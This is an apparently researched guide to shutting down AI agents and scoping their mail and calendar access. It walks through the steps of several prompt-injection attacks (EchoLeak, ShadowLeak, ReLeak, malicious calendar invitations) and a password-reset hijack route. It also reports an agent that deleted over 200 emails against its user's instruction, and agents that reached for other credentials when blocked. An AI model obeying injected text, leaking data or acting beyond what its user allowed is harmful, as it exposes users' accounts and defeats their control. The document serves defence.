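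Even a complete entry shows only that the agent acted under Ana's authority, not whether she asked for the payment or a supplier's email prompted it. To find out, the company has to keep, under the same request number, the agent's instructions, the material it read and the tools it called. It should store this record where the agent can't change it, in case an attacker has taken over the agent. The record will contain much of Ana's mail, so the company also has to limit who can read it and decide how long to keep it.

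## Shutting an agent down and removing its access

Suppose Ana has left the company. Her manager, Erik, disabled her agent, and after a month nobody has asked for it back. He now has to decommission it by removing its identity, credentials, grants and stored data. Deleting its entry in the company directory is quick but can leave much of its access in place.

For example, Ana may have connected the agent to an outside expense service and an outside booking service. Each has its own authorization server, which recorded her approval and issued the agent a refresh token. Neither server automatically receives a message when Erik deletes the agent from the directory, so both may keep accepting its tokens, including any stolen copies. Stopping the agent program doesn't cancel those tokens either. In the classification by Otsuka and colleagues, a running process is short-lived, while a delegated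 identity lasts as long as its grant.

API keys also have to be disabled one service at a time. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket advises disabling each key on the provider's own platform. Greene also recommends giving each agent a unique key, so that a company can tell which agent is running up charges. Unique keys make it easier to retire a single agent too, because disabling a shared key stops every agent that uses it.

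### The shutdown procedure

For a planned retirement, Erik can work through these steps in order:

| Step | Why it comes at this point | What survives if he skips it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop new tasks | Each new task can start helpers and leave more unfinished work | Triggers that can start the agent again |
| 2. Disable the identity | Otherwise the agent can replace tokens as fast as he cancels them | The agent's ability to get new tokens |
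| 3. Revoke refresh tokens | They can produce new access tokens | Tokens that may work again if someone re-enables the agent |
| 4. Revoke access tokens | The agent can no longer replace them | Access until the last token expires |
| 5. Withdraw consent and delete keys at each outside service | These services have their own records, which the earlier steps may not have changed | Grants and keys, some with no end date |
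| 6. Cancel schedules and mail rules the agent created | The agent can no longer recreate them | Automatic actions that don't need the agent |
| 7. Revoke access it passed to other agents | The agent can no longer pass on more | Helpers that still act on Ana's authority |
| 8. Delete or transfer its memory and files | The agent can no longer add to them | Copies of Ana's mail and other data |
| 9. Secure the logs | They now include the shutdown itself | Possibly no record of what the agent did |
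| 10. Test that access fails | The test covers all the earlier steps | Any mistake he made along the way |

In step 1, Erik has to find everything that can start the agent. One common trigger is a webhook, a web address that starts a program when it receives a request. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on Arrakis Security's analysis of thousands of agents in its customers' systems. The analysis found that someone outside the organization could still start about a quarter of the dormant agents through an unsigned webhook, which gives the agent no way to verify who sent the request.

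Mail rules can stay active after the agent is shut down because the mail service runs them. If Ana's agent created a rule that forwards supplier mail to an outside address, the service can keep forwarding that mail without a token from the agent. Removing helpers' access takes a separate step because their exchanged tokens can stay valid longer than the agent's.

Erik should delete the directory entry and the agent's stored credentials last. He needs the entry to see what the agent could access, and he may need the credentials to cancel its tokens.

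### Revoking a token under OAuth

Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, also known as RFC 7009, define a standard way for a client to cancel a token:

1. The client sends the token to a special address at the authorization server, along with its own client ID and any credentials it has there.
2. The server checks the credentials and verifies that it issued the token to this client.
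3. The server invalidates the token and, depending on its policy, related tokens and the underlying grant.

The request therefore has to come from the agent or someone who can authenticate as it. If Erik wipes the agent's stored tokens and credentials first, he can't use this method at the expense service. A user can normally withdraw her approval at the service, but Ana has left, so Erik would need an administrator there to do it. At the company's own authorization server, an administrator can cancel the tokens directly, even after step 2 has stopped the agent from signing in.

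The standard requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. A service that only verifies a token's signature won't detect that the token has been revoked. For such services, Lodderstedt and colleagues suggest short-lived access tokens or a separate exchange with the authorization server, but they don't define that exchange.

Servers differ in what else they cancel when a client revokes a refresh token. ezeep's *Token Revocation* explains that customers can't revoke access tokens, which may stay valid for up to an hour after the refresh token is gone. ezeep forbids clients from using them after that point, but the rule wouldn't stop a thief. Resend's *Revoke Token* says that revoking the refresh token ends the whole grant and cancels every token issued under it. Connect2id's *OAuth 2.0 token revocation endpoint* describes a server that goes further,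 cancelling all the tokens the client holds for the same user and deleting any stored record of her authorization. Erik has to check each provider's documentation to find out what one revocation request cancels.

A success code (200) in reply to a cancellation request is weak evidence that the right token has stopped working, because the server also returns 200 when the submitted token is invalid. If someone copies a refresh token without its last character, the server can return 200 while the real token still works. If the server returns 503, the client must assume the token still exists and try again later. Even after a successful cancellation, some of the provider's servers may briefly accept the token until they receive the update.

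### What remains in Microsoft Entra

An Entra administrator can disable one agent, a blueprint or all agents in the organization. Disabling a blueprint blocks its existing agents and prevents anyone from creating new ones. Microsoft cautions that disabling all agents can degrade some Microsoft products and lead teams to use less transparent software accounts. At each level, re-enabling restores the agents' access, so disabling is useful while Erik waits to see whether anyone misses the agent, but it doesn't complete the retirement.

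According to Microsoft, when an administrator deletes an agent identity or its blueprint, the agent's user account, if it has one, stays in the directory. The account can't sign in, but the directory doesn't show it as disabled or deleted. An administrator has to remove it manually with Microsoft Graph or PowerShell, a command-line tool.

An orphaned account of this kind is less dangerous than a live token because nobody can sign in with it. But a reviewer may mistake it for an active account, and colleagues may keep sharing files with it. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* reports that Microsoft's documentation once contained a leftover note, since removed, asking engineers to confirm whether deleting an agent also removed its user account.

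Disabling a shared blueprint can affect other organizations. Microsoft's instructions use an option called "Disable in all tenants" (a tenant is one organization's directory), and Microsoft warns that related agents in other tenants may fail or lose functionality. Suppose a software vendor offers one invoice agent to 200 companies through the same blueprint. If a thief has the blueprint's credential, the vendor may have good reason to stop all 200 companies' agents at once. If only one customer is leaving, that customer should disable the agents in its own directory.

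Erik should also save the agent's directory IDs before he deletes it. Microsoft's audit logs don't separate agents from other identities by default. They list actions by an agent identity under software accounts and actions by its user account under users. To confirm that an agent was involved, an investigator has to look up the ID in the directory, which may be impossible after Erik deletes the entry.

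### Four events that need different handling

Reasons to remove an agent's access include the agent's retirement, the end of a task, a user's departure, the arrival of a new version and a suspected attack. The right response depends on which of these applies.

| Event | What to remove | What to keep | Unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task ends | Tokens and permissions for that task, including helpers' tokens | The agent's identity and any standing grants | Close it or give it to the user |
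| The user leaves | All her grants and the agent's copies of her data | Other users' grants, if they share the agent | Give it to her manager or successor |
| A new version replaces the agent | The old version's triggers and credentials, after a handover | Grants that still suit the new version | Let the old version finish if it is safe |
| Someone suspects a compromise | All access, at once | Logs, memory and files, as evidence | Stop it and check recent completed work |

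If Ana shared the agent with Ben, disabling it when she left would also interrupt his payroll work. The company should revoke only her grants, including those at outside services, and delete the memory the agent kept for her. If the agent holds a single grant for the whole team, the company can't separate her access from Ben's.

When a company replaces an agent with a new version, the main danger is running both at once. If both run on the same schedule with the same list, they may pay the same invoices twice. The company should move one schedule at a time, turning it off in the old version before turning it on in the new one. After a small bug fix, the agent can reasonably keep its existing grants. If the new version has more tools or runs on a different model, users should approve it again, because their earlier approval didn't cover those changes. If both versions use the same identifier,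 the company also has to make the old software fail its check at the next credential renewal. Otherwise, a forgotten copy could keep working under the shared identifier.

If the company suspects a compromise, it should disable the agent's identity first instead of letting current tasks finish, which would give the attacker more time. Several people can then work on tokens, outside services and helpers in parallel. One of them should copy the agent's memory and recent instructions before anyone deletes them. The company must also replace any other credentials the agent could read. If Ana's mailbox contains a password for a supplier's website, cancelling the agent's tokens doesn't change that password.

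### The theft of Drift's tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to copy customer data from many companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites and connected to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations.

The attackers first broke into a code repository belonging to Salesloft, the company behind Drift. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, they then entered Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens for its customers' connections. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 August and at least 18 August. On 20 August, about 12 days after the first known use of the stolen access, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked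 all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. Making the access tokens expire sooner would not by itself have stopped the attackers, because they also had refresh tokens.

One vendor could end Drift's OAuth connections centrally, so customers didn't each have to cancel their Salesforce tokens. But where a customer had connected Drift to another service with an API key, Salesloft told the customer to revoke the key at that service. Revoking those keys depended on hundreds of customers reading a notice and acting on it.

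Cancelling the Salesforce tokens also left a separate grant in place. Drift Email had its own tokens, which an attacker used on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this on 28 August and revoked the tokens in response. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, received no notice that it had been affected. It investigated anyway and found that its Salesforce data was safe but Drift Email had exposed one mailbox.

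For Cloudflare, the revocation came too late to prevent the theft. Cloudflare (2025) traced the attacker's first sign-in to 12 August. On 17 August, the attacker copied the text of Cloudflare's customer support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft revoked the connection three days later, and on 23 August Cloudflare learned that the attack had affected it. It searched the stolen text, found 104 of its own API tokens that might give access to customers' systems, and replaced them all. The attacker had deleted the export job to hide the theft, but Cloudflare reconstructed it from the remaining logs.

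Faster revocation would have helped little without faster detection. Once someone had noticed the attack, a central switch could stop further access to Salesforce, but it couldn't recover the copied data or disable the credentials in it. A company connecting an agent to its customer records should therefore set an alert for unusually large exports and limit how much the agent can copy.

### Memory and files

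During the response, Salesforce also disconnected Salesloft's other products as a precaution. Salesloft told customers that its AI agents for research and email would keep working with the data they had already copied. This helped customers whose connection was down, but it also shows that cutting off an agent's access doesn't delete the data it has stored.

Ana's agent may have notes about her suppliers, a searchable copy of her mail, draft replies and downloaded invoices. Some of these may be in the agent program's own storage and others at the company that hosts it. Erik needs a list of these places before he deletes anything. He should ask the hosting company how long it keeps backups, because a copy may remain there for months after he deletes the visible one.

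Some of the agent's files should be kept. The company may need the invoices for its accounts, and colleagues may depend on a spreadsheet that the agent owns. Erik should transfer such files to a person or a team before he deletes the agent's account. The notes are harder to pass on because they mix supplier details with private information from Ana's mail. Her successor's agent can start with an empty memory and a short, reviewed handover document.

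The company should separate logs from the agent's memory and set a different retention period for each. It has little reason to keep a searchable copy of Ana's mailbox once the agent has been shut down, but it may need proof of a payment for years. After a suspected compromise, investigators should keep a protected copy of everything, including material otherwise due for deletion, until they have finished.

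### Half-finished work

Lodderstedt and colleagues require clients to be ready for a token to stop working at any time. For an agent, this has to include recording each step outside its own memory. Suppose Ana's agent is paying eight invoices when the company cuts its access. It has paid five, sent a sixth payment without receiving a reply, and not started the last two.

A person can take over the two unpaid invoices. The payment service may have paid the sixth invoice just before the connection ended, so someone should look up its request number there before sending the payment again. Otherwise, the supplier could be paid twice. Payment agents can also leave refunds and open orders to resolve after this check.

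In a planned shutdown, Erik can avoid most of this by stopping new tasks and giving the agent, say, an hour to finish its current ones. He should set a firm deadline, since a task that waits for a supplier's reply could keep the agent running for weeks. At the deadline, the agent program should produce a list of completed, uncertain and unstarted steps. Erik can check the list against the services' logs in case the agent recorded something incorrectly.

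After a suspected compromise, the company shouldn't let the agent finish its tasks or restore its access so it can clean up. If the agent sent a meeting invitation but hadn't booked a room, a colleague can book one with her own account. Someone other than the agent should also check its recently completed work, since the attacker may have altered payments or messages that looked normal.

The company should also stop the agent program, because an agent that gets errors from the mail service might try a key saved on the laptop or a browser where someone is still signed in. The models in Yang and colleagues' tests similarly turned to broader tools. The program should treat a shutdown as final and prevent the model from looking for another way to complete the task.

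Reconnecting an agent creates similar problems. While Salesforce and Salesloft were disconnected, each continued to collect changes. Salesloft staff helped customers reconcile the two sets of data before turning synchronization back on. If Erik later re-enables Ana's agent, somebody should first remove tasks that people have completed by hand, or the agent may do them again.

### Testing the shutdown

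Erik can test the shutdown by trying each old credential. He should present the refresh token to the authorization server, use the access token for a harmless read request, try the API keys and send a request to the webhook. He needs to keep protected copies until he has finished. An access token that still works may not have expired yet, so he should repeat the test after the longest token lifetime has passed. The services' logs should show refusals, which confirm that his requests reached them.

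Few organizations seem to practice shutting down their AI systems. In 2026, ISACA, a professional association, polled more than 3,400 professionals in IT audit, security and related fields. Only 12% reported having a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down AI systems. According to ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 56% didn't know how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident. Another 32% believed they could do it within an hour, and 7% expected it to take longer, according to ISACA's preview of the results. The question covered AI systems in general, and halting a system is usually less work than removing its access everywhere, so fully retiring an agent probably takes longer than these answers suggest.

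Retirement also lags behind other controls. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026), 68% of organizations reported reviewing agents' permissions, but only 21% had a formal process for retiring agents, and 19% were highly confident that they fully retire them. Token Security, which commissioned the survey, sells tools for managing software identities and benefits if the problem looks serious.

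Arrakis sells security products too, but its figures come from examining agents instead of surveying managers. About 76% of the enabled agents it examined hadn't run in 60 days, and 44% hadn't run in 180 days. Some agents run only once a quarter, so the 180-day figure is the better sign of neglect. Pogorelec also reports that 19% of agents used non-expiring API keys or tokens stored in their configurations. The sample covers only Arrakis's customers, but it is hard to see why so many agents would need live access after half a year without running.

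Giving each agent a named owner may make it easier to shut down. Zorz (2026), in *AI agent governance has an off switch problem*, describes a November survey of 214 leaders in which two out of three couldn't cut off an agent in a single step. Companies with a named owner for every agent were almost three times as likely to have that ability. The survey doesn't establish that naming owners made the difference, since a well-run company may do both. But an owner gives the company someone to ask which outside services the agent used, which is the information Erik would most likely be missing.

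## Email and calendar agents

Ana's mailbox gave her agent wider reach than any other service it used. The mailbox holds years of correspondence, and anyone can send mail to it. When the company connected the agent in March, an administrator had to choose from the mail provider's permissions, which don't closely match what Ana wants.

### Reading, drafting, sending and deleting

Ana wants the agent to read her mail, write replies and move junk to the trash. For the first few weeks she wants to check each reply herself, so the agent should be able to draft but not send. She never wants it to delete anything permanently. The table lists the narrowest suitable permission for each task in Gmail and in Microsoft Graph.

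| Task | Gmail | Microsoft Graph, delegated |
|---|---|---|
| See senders and subjects only | `gmail.metadata` | `Mail.ReadBasic` |
| Read messages | `gmail.readonly` | `Mail.Read` |
| Write drafts | `gmail.compose`, which also allows sending | `Mail.ReadWrite`, which also allows reading, editing and deleting |
| Send | `gmail.send` | `Mail.Send` |
| Move messages to the trash | `gmail.modify`, which also allows reading, drafting and sending | `Mail.ReadWrite` |
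| Delete permanently | The full-access mail scope | `Mail.ReadWrite` |
| Create filters or rules | `gmail.settings.basic` | `MailboxSettings.ReadWrite` |

An agent with permission to save Gmail drafts can also send them, because Google defines `gmail.compose` as permission to "manage drafts and send emails". Microsoft separates the two, so if a user approves `Mail.ReadWrite` but not `Mail.Send`, the mail service rejects the agent's attempts to send.

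A variant of the Microsoft permission also covers mail that other people share with the user. According to Microsoft Graph Permissions Explorer's *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared*, it doesn't allow sending either and doesn't need an administrator's approval. Unless the company has restricted what employees can approve, Ana could give her agent access to the accounts team's shared mailbox without asking anyone on the team.

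In Gmail, only the full-access scope lets an agent delete mail permanently without moving it to the trash first, and Google tells developers to request that scope only if they need this ability. Microsoft's `Mail.ReadWrite` doesn't separate permanent deletion from moving mail to the trash, so on Microsoft 365 the company has to enforce Ana's ban on permanent deletion with a policy check in front of the agent's tools.

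`Mail.ReadWrite` also lets software rewrite received messages. An attacker who controlled the agent could change the bank account number in a supplier's old email, and Ana would find the false number when she looked it up. Microsoft's *Upcoming Breaking Changes to Modifying Sensitive Email Properties via Graph API* (2026) announces that from 31 December 2026, changing the subject, body or recipients of a received message will require a separate permission, `Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite`, which an administrator must approve.

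### When the tools are narrower than the token

A developer can leave the "send" tool out of an agent without removing its permission to send. In July 2026, Drag's *Gmail MCP Server* counted ten tools in Google's own server for connecting agents to Gmail, none of which could send or delete. Users still had to approve the `gmail.compose` scope, which allows sending through Gmail's regular API. A program that held the resulting token could try to send email that way.

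Google has since added tools that send, reply to, forward and trash messages. A user who granted access in July, thinking it covered only drafts, had already given permission to send.

Google's *MCP Tools Reference* lists two more scopes that the drafting tool accepts, `gmail.drafts` and `gmail.drafts.create`. Their names suggest the permission Ana is looking for, but Google's general list of Gmail scopes doesn't include them. Before relying on either, an administrator should obtain a token with that scope alone and confirm that it can't be used to send a message. A cruder solution that works today is to give the agent `gmail.readonly` and have it show its suggested reply in its own window, so that Ana can copy the text into Gmail.

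Google's server also requests the user's approval before sensitive actions such as sending. This helps if the model has followed a hidden instruction. But the agent program relays the user's answer, so the approval is no more reliable than any other click in the agent's interface. An administrator's block is stronger because a user's approval can't override it.

### One mailbox or every mailbox

Delegated permissions give an agent access to Ana's mailbox and, at most, the mailboxes that others share with her. An IT department setting up agents for four hundred analysts may not want to wait for each analyst to sign in. Both providers let the department skip these sign-ins by granting access to every mailbox in the company.

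Google's version is domain-wide delegation. An administrator approves a service account, which is an account for software, along with a set of scopes. The software then specifies a user and receives a token for that user's data. In Workato's *Gmail MCP server*, for instance, the service account impersonates whichever user's address someone entered during setup. If S is the set of approved scopes, the software's effective rights are

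E(t) = S ∩ (U_Ana(t) ∪ U_Ben(t) ∪ U_Carl(t) ∪ …)

where the union runs over everyone in the domain. Each request stays within one person's rights, but the software picks the person, and none of them has granted it anything. Someone who stole the service account's key could read the finance director's mail as easily as Carl's. The administrator can shrink S, for example to reading only, but the delegation still covers every user.

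Google normally rejects requests to its Gmail agent server unless the developer has marked the OAuth client as an AI agent. Developers can't mark service accounts this way, so Google exempts them and relies on the administrator's delegation settings. It still requests approval for sensitive actions.

Microsoft's version is the application permission. One such permission, listed in Microsoft Graph Permissions Explorer as *Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite.All*, lets software create, read, change and delete mail in all mailboxes. Administrators can limit many mail permissions to a chosen group of mailboxes with role-based access control (RBAC) for Applications, a feature of Microsoft's mail system, Exchange. But an RBAC assignment adds to the permissions the software already has. If someone has already approved the unrestricted permission in Entra, the software keeps access to every mailbox until an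 administrator removes that approval. Two customers who commented on Microsoft's March announcement asked for the new `Mail-Advanced` permissions to work with RBAC for Applications because they considered the unrestricted versions too broad.

Administrators are responsible for limiting P(t) for agents that connect through delegated access. Google lets them mark each Workspace agent as trusted, limited to specific scopes, or blocked. By default, agents can request access to all of a user's Google data, so the company has no limit in place until an administrator changes this setting.

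Ana's agent serves only her, so it needs neither of the company-wide methods.

### Whose name the recipient sees

Suppose the agent may send some messages. A mail system can present them to a supplier in several ways:

| Method | What the supplier sees | Where a reply goes |
|---|---|---|
| Send as Ana | Ana | Ana's inbox |
| Send on behalf of Ana | "Finance Agent on behalf of Ana" | Usually Ana's inbox |
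| The agent's own mailbox | Finance Agent | The agent's inbox |

*What are the permissions needed for Microsoft Graph?*, a guide from the software vendor PoliteMail, links `Mail.Send` with sending as a user and `Mail.Send.Shared` with sending on behalf of someone. If an agent emails a supplier using `Mail.Send` with Ana's delegated access, Microsoft's log can record both Ana and the agent, but the supplier sees only Ana. Delegated access can therefore look like impersonation to the recipient.

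Google's *New enterprise security controls for Workspace Studio enable expanded collaboration use cases* (2026) describes a setting for flows, the automated workflows that employees build in Workspace Studio without writing code. An administrator can choose whether a flow's actions appear under its owner's name or under the flow's name with the owner shown beside it. The second option is the default, but so far only for newly created flows. Each new flow also runs with only the privileges it needs, rather than all of its owner's privileges.

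A supplier who receives "we accept the new price" from Ana will treat it as her word. She should use her own name for replies she has read, and the agent's name for anything it sends without her reading it. One drawback is that the agent's name reveals to would-be attackers that a language model reads this mail, but hiding instructions in an email takes so little effort that they can try it on everyone anyway.

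Giving the agent its own mailbox also lets Ana forward only the mail she wants handled, so the agent cannot read the rest of her correspondence.

### Password-reset links and one-time codes

Ana has an account at a travel website that she never connected to her agent. The website has no record of the agent, and the agent holds no token for it. It can still get in:

1. Someone enters Ana's address on the website's "forgot password" page.
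2. The website emails her a link.
3. The agent reads the email, as its mail scope allows.
4. Whoever has the link sets a new password and signs in as Ana.

The person in step 1 could be an attacker who has hidden an instruction in another email, telling the agent to pass the link on. An agent with web access could also carry out all the steps itself, perhaps to finish a booking after finding no other way in.

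The agent's access to Ana's mail passes every check at the mail service, because Ana may read her mail, she let the agent read it, and the company allows that. The travel website doesn't check Ana's grant, G(t), or the company's policy, P(t), because it receives a normal sign-in with a valid password. The agent then has all of Ana's rights there. It stays within Ana's own rights, U(t), at both services, so it follows the rule that an agent's rights stay within its user's. But it has exceeded its grant, because Ana agreed only to let it read messages, not to change her passwords.

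A token that lets an agent read all of a user's mail also covers password reset links, but the consent screen she agreed to is misleading. "View your email messages" doesn't mention that she is handing over every account that uses this address for recovery.

One-time codes sent by email have the same weakness. They are meant to stop a thief who already knows the password, and an agent that leaks the code removes that protection. *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) reports that researchers found a flaw in Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, that exposed such codes along with sensitive emails.

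A password set in step 4 still works after the agent's mail token expires or is revoked, so after a suspected compromise Ana has to check every account whose reset links go to this mailbox.

No permission in either provider's list means "all mail except reset links". That leaves several partial remedies:

- Ana can move account recovery to an address the agent can't read, and use passkeys or an authenticator app instead of emailed codes. This protects her best, but she has to find all the accounts first.
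- The company can put a gateway between the agent and the mailbox. A gateway that blocks messages with phrases such as "reset your password" will miss some. One that passes on only mail from approved suppliers and colleagues is safer, though the agent then can't help with mail from anyone new.
- The gateway can hold back new mail for an hour. Many one-time codes expire within minutes, and an agent that sorts mail at three in the morning doesn't need the latest messages. Some reset links last a day, however, so a delay works better for codes than for links.

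### Leaks from an agent that can only read

An agent can leak data without having permission to send email. The best-documented example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions using their mail and files. Researchers at Aim Security found the flaw in January 2025. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct how the flaw worked.

An attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions worded as an ordinary business request, and Microsoft's filter for injected text didn't catch them. The employee didn't have to open the email. When she later asked Copilot a question, it retrieved the email along with internal documents, followed the instructions, and put confidential details into a web address in its answer. Her app loaded that address automatically, sending the details to the attacker.

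Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so removing a send permission would have changed nothing. It had access to confidential material and read text from a stranger, and its answers could trigger a request to an outside server. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before Aim published it in June, and found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US government's vulnerability database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

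The same paper describes ShadowLeak, which affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when a user had connected it to Gmail. A crafted email led the agent to collect sensitive data from the inbox, add it to an attacker's web address, and visit that address. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so monitoring on the user's computer or employer's network might not detect it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. There were no known victims.

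Reddy and Gujral propose that assistants keep outside email apart from internal documents and consider where a text came from when deciding what it may influence. They concede that stricter separation would make Copilot less useful, because it might ignore relevant information. A simple version for Ana's agent would block access to the budget file whenever the agent is handling mail from outside the company.

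Copilot remained vulnerable after Microsoft's earlier fixes. On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs published ReLeak, a set of three new attacks that use an unopened email to make Copilot leak data. One of them got past a documented block on outgoing traffic (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026). Microsoft patched all three between 17 September and 15 November, and Cato knows of no real attacks using them. The researchers said "too little progress has been made" since they exposed a similar flaw a year earlier (Faisal, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, 2026).

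These were all demonstrations by researchers, but criminals have begun to try such attacks too. Trent (2026), in *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox*, describes an invoice fraud that Sublime Security observed on 22 October. The emails went mainly to financial controllers, asked for about $88,000 and offered a discount that would soon expire. They also contained hidden text that an email agent could read. Trent doesn't report that any agent obeyed it, but the attackers thought enough of their targets might use mail agents to justify the extra work.

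Google advises users of its Gmail server to avoid letting an AI application process email from unverified sources. That advice is hard to follow with a mail agent, since much of its job is to handle such email. The safeguards therefore have to be limits on what the agent can access and where it can send data.

### The agent that deleted its user's mail

An agent can also do harm without an attacker. In February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her main inbox. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to" (TechBriefly, 2026). The agent had followed this instruction for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her main inbox it deleted more than 200 emails. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

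Yue says that the larger inbox filled the model's context, the limited amount of text it can work with at once. The agent program then compressed the earlier conversation to make room and lost her instruction, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. This is plausible but rests on her own account. The story also became exaggerated as it spread. Fortune (2026) reported that one speaker at a conference in March said the agent had deleted "her entire inbox".

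Her instruction was only text in the model's context, and the agent had permission to delete the whole time. If the agent had only had permission to read, the mail service would have refused every deletion, even if the instruction was no longer in the model's context. With Gmail's `gmail.modify` permission, the agent could have moved the messages to the trash, but she could have restored them from there.

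Weeks of good behavior on the test inbox were also weaker evidence than they seemed, because that inbox was too small to fill the agent's context window. A trial of Ana's agent should include a copy of a mailbox as large as hers. She should also know how to use her phone to disconnect the agent at the mail service.

### Ana's calendar and her colleagues' calendars

A calendar seems less sensitive than a mailbox, and an agent that only looks for a free half hour needs very little from it. The providers divide the access like this:

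| Task | Google Calendar | Microsoft Graph, delegated |
|---|---|---|
| See when people are busy | `calendar.events.freebusy` | `Calendars.ReadBasic`, which also shows event titles |
| Read event details | `calendar.events.readonly` | `Calendars.Read` |
| Change events on the user's own calendars | `calendar.events.owned` | `Calendars.ReadWrite` |
| Change events on shared calendars too | `calendar.events` | `Calendars.ReadWrite.Shared` |

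Developers don't always choose the narrowest scope. Nylas, which sells ready-made mail and calendar connections, requests `calendar.readonly` even to check free and busy times. Google's setup guide for agents lists the free/busy scope alongside the scope for reading events. A developer who copies the whole list gives the agent access to every event's details, making the free/busy scope redundant.

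Ana's agent can read events she marks as private because it uses her access, and the setting hides details only from people she shares her calendar with. If she has a hospital appointment on Tuesday, the agent might mention it to a supplier when explaining why she can't meet that day. If the agent could see only that she was busy, it couldn't reveal the reason.

Access to colleagues' calendars raises a question of consent. Ben has shared his calendar, including event details, with Ana so that she can plan around payroll deadlines. Her agent can read it too if its scope covers shared calendars. Ana is within her rights to allow this, but Ben chose to trust Ana and may not know that a language model now reads his appointments. If he also let her edit the calendar, an agent with `calendar.events` could cancel his meetings.

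Google's server requests approval before an agent modifies shared events, which helps with cancellations but doesn't limit what the agent can read. The agent only needs to see free/busy times on Ben's calendar. The closest permission Microsoft offers reveals more than that, so a company on Microsoft 365 should have a small program look up the times and pass only those to the agent.

### Invitations carry text in both directions

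When an agent adds guests to an event, the calendar service normally emails them an invitation containing the event's title and description. An agent without permission to send mail can therefore still write to anyone. A hidden instruction could cause the agent to invite an outside address to a "budget call" and paste the budget into the description. Changing or cancelling an event can also send messages.

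Ana's company can prevent this with a rule in front of the calendar tool, in the same simplified notation as her payment rule:

```text
allow create_event  when every guest in approved_contacts
                    and title in standard_titles
                    and description == ""
```

The fixed titles matter because a title can carry data just as a description can. Anything outside the rule goes to Ana for approval.

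Calendar invitations can also expose an agent to text written by strangers. Google Calendar can be set to add invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user has responded by email. If Ana's calendar adds invitations from everyone, anyone who knows her email address can put text in it, and her agent will read that text the next time she asks about her day.

### The study of malicious invitations

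In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested Google's Gemini assistants for the web, for phones and in Google Assistant by sending their own accounts calendar invitations, and in some cases emails, with harmful instructions in the titles or subject lines. They then asked the assistant an everyday question about upcoming events or recent mail. Often the assistant took the harmful action only after they sent a second harmless message, such as "thanks".

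The assistant deleted calendar events, revealed meeting titles and an email's subject, started a video call that showed the user, and opened the windows in a smart home. Opening the windows matters most for permissions because the instruction arrived through the calendar but the action used a home-control tool. The attacker could therefore reach whatever else the user had connected to the same assistant.

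The study covers 14 scenarios. Not all of them are new demonstrations. For disinformation, Nassi and colleagues relied on somebody else's earlier work, and their computer worm is an extrapolation from the email leak. They rated each scenario by its worst impact and by a likelihood score, which is the average of six ratings from 0 to 3, where 3 is best for the attacker. A typical attack needed only a laptop (3), a computer science graduate's skills (2), no special timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day's work (3) and a common action by the victim (2):

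(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

Anything 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely". The researchers conclude that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, although their own list has 10 of 14 in that range, which is 71%. These ratings are the researchers' judgments. The study doesn't measure how often attacks succeed, so Ana can't use it to estimate how likely her agent is to obey a malicious invitation.

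Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google in February 2025. Google responded by adding more confirmations for sensitive actions, handling web addresses more strictly and improving its detection of injected text. It deployed these changes to all users before the study came out.

The paper also estimates how far a set of defenses it recommends would reduce the risk. With them in place, it assumes that an attacker would need a cluster of graphics processors, expert skills, detailed knowledge of the defenses and months of preparation. The score falls to

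(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.17

which is "unlikely", and no threat remains above medium risk. But the cutoff is 1.2. If preparation took three weeks instead of several months, the score would rise to 1.33, and the most harmful attacks would be back at high risk. The estimate is too sensitive to carry much weight, and the ReLeak team's success against Copilot's defenses is a reason to doubt that such attacks will stay so difficult.

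One recommended defense is to require an assistant that has read anything from outside to get the user's confirmation before it starts another agent or app. Ana's company could apply this rule without relying on the model to recognize bad text or make any other judgment, because the agent program keeps track of which tools it has already called.

### Recommended permissions

For Ana's mail agent, the company should allow the following:

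| Right | Setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Ana's mailbox only, through a gateway that passes on approved senders and holds back sign-in messages | Scopes can't filter by sender, and reset links open other accounts |
| Draft | Yes | Ana sees the text before it leaves |
| Send | Only to approved addresses, and only after a trial period with drafts | A reply to a stranger can carry her data out |
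| Delete | Move to trash only | She can undo a mistake |
| Create filters or forwarding rules | No | They keep running after a shutdown |
| Load images or open links from mail | No | A web address can carry data to an attacker |

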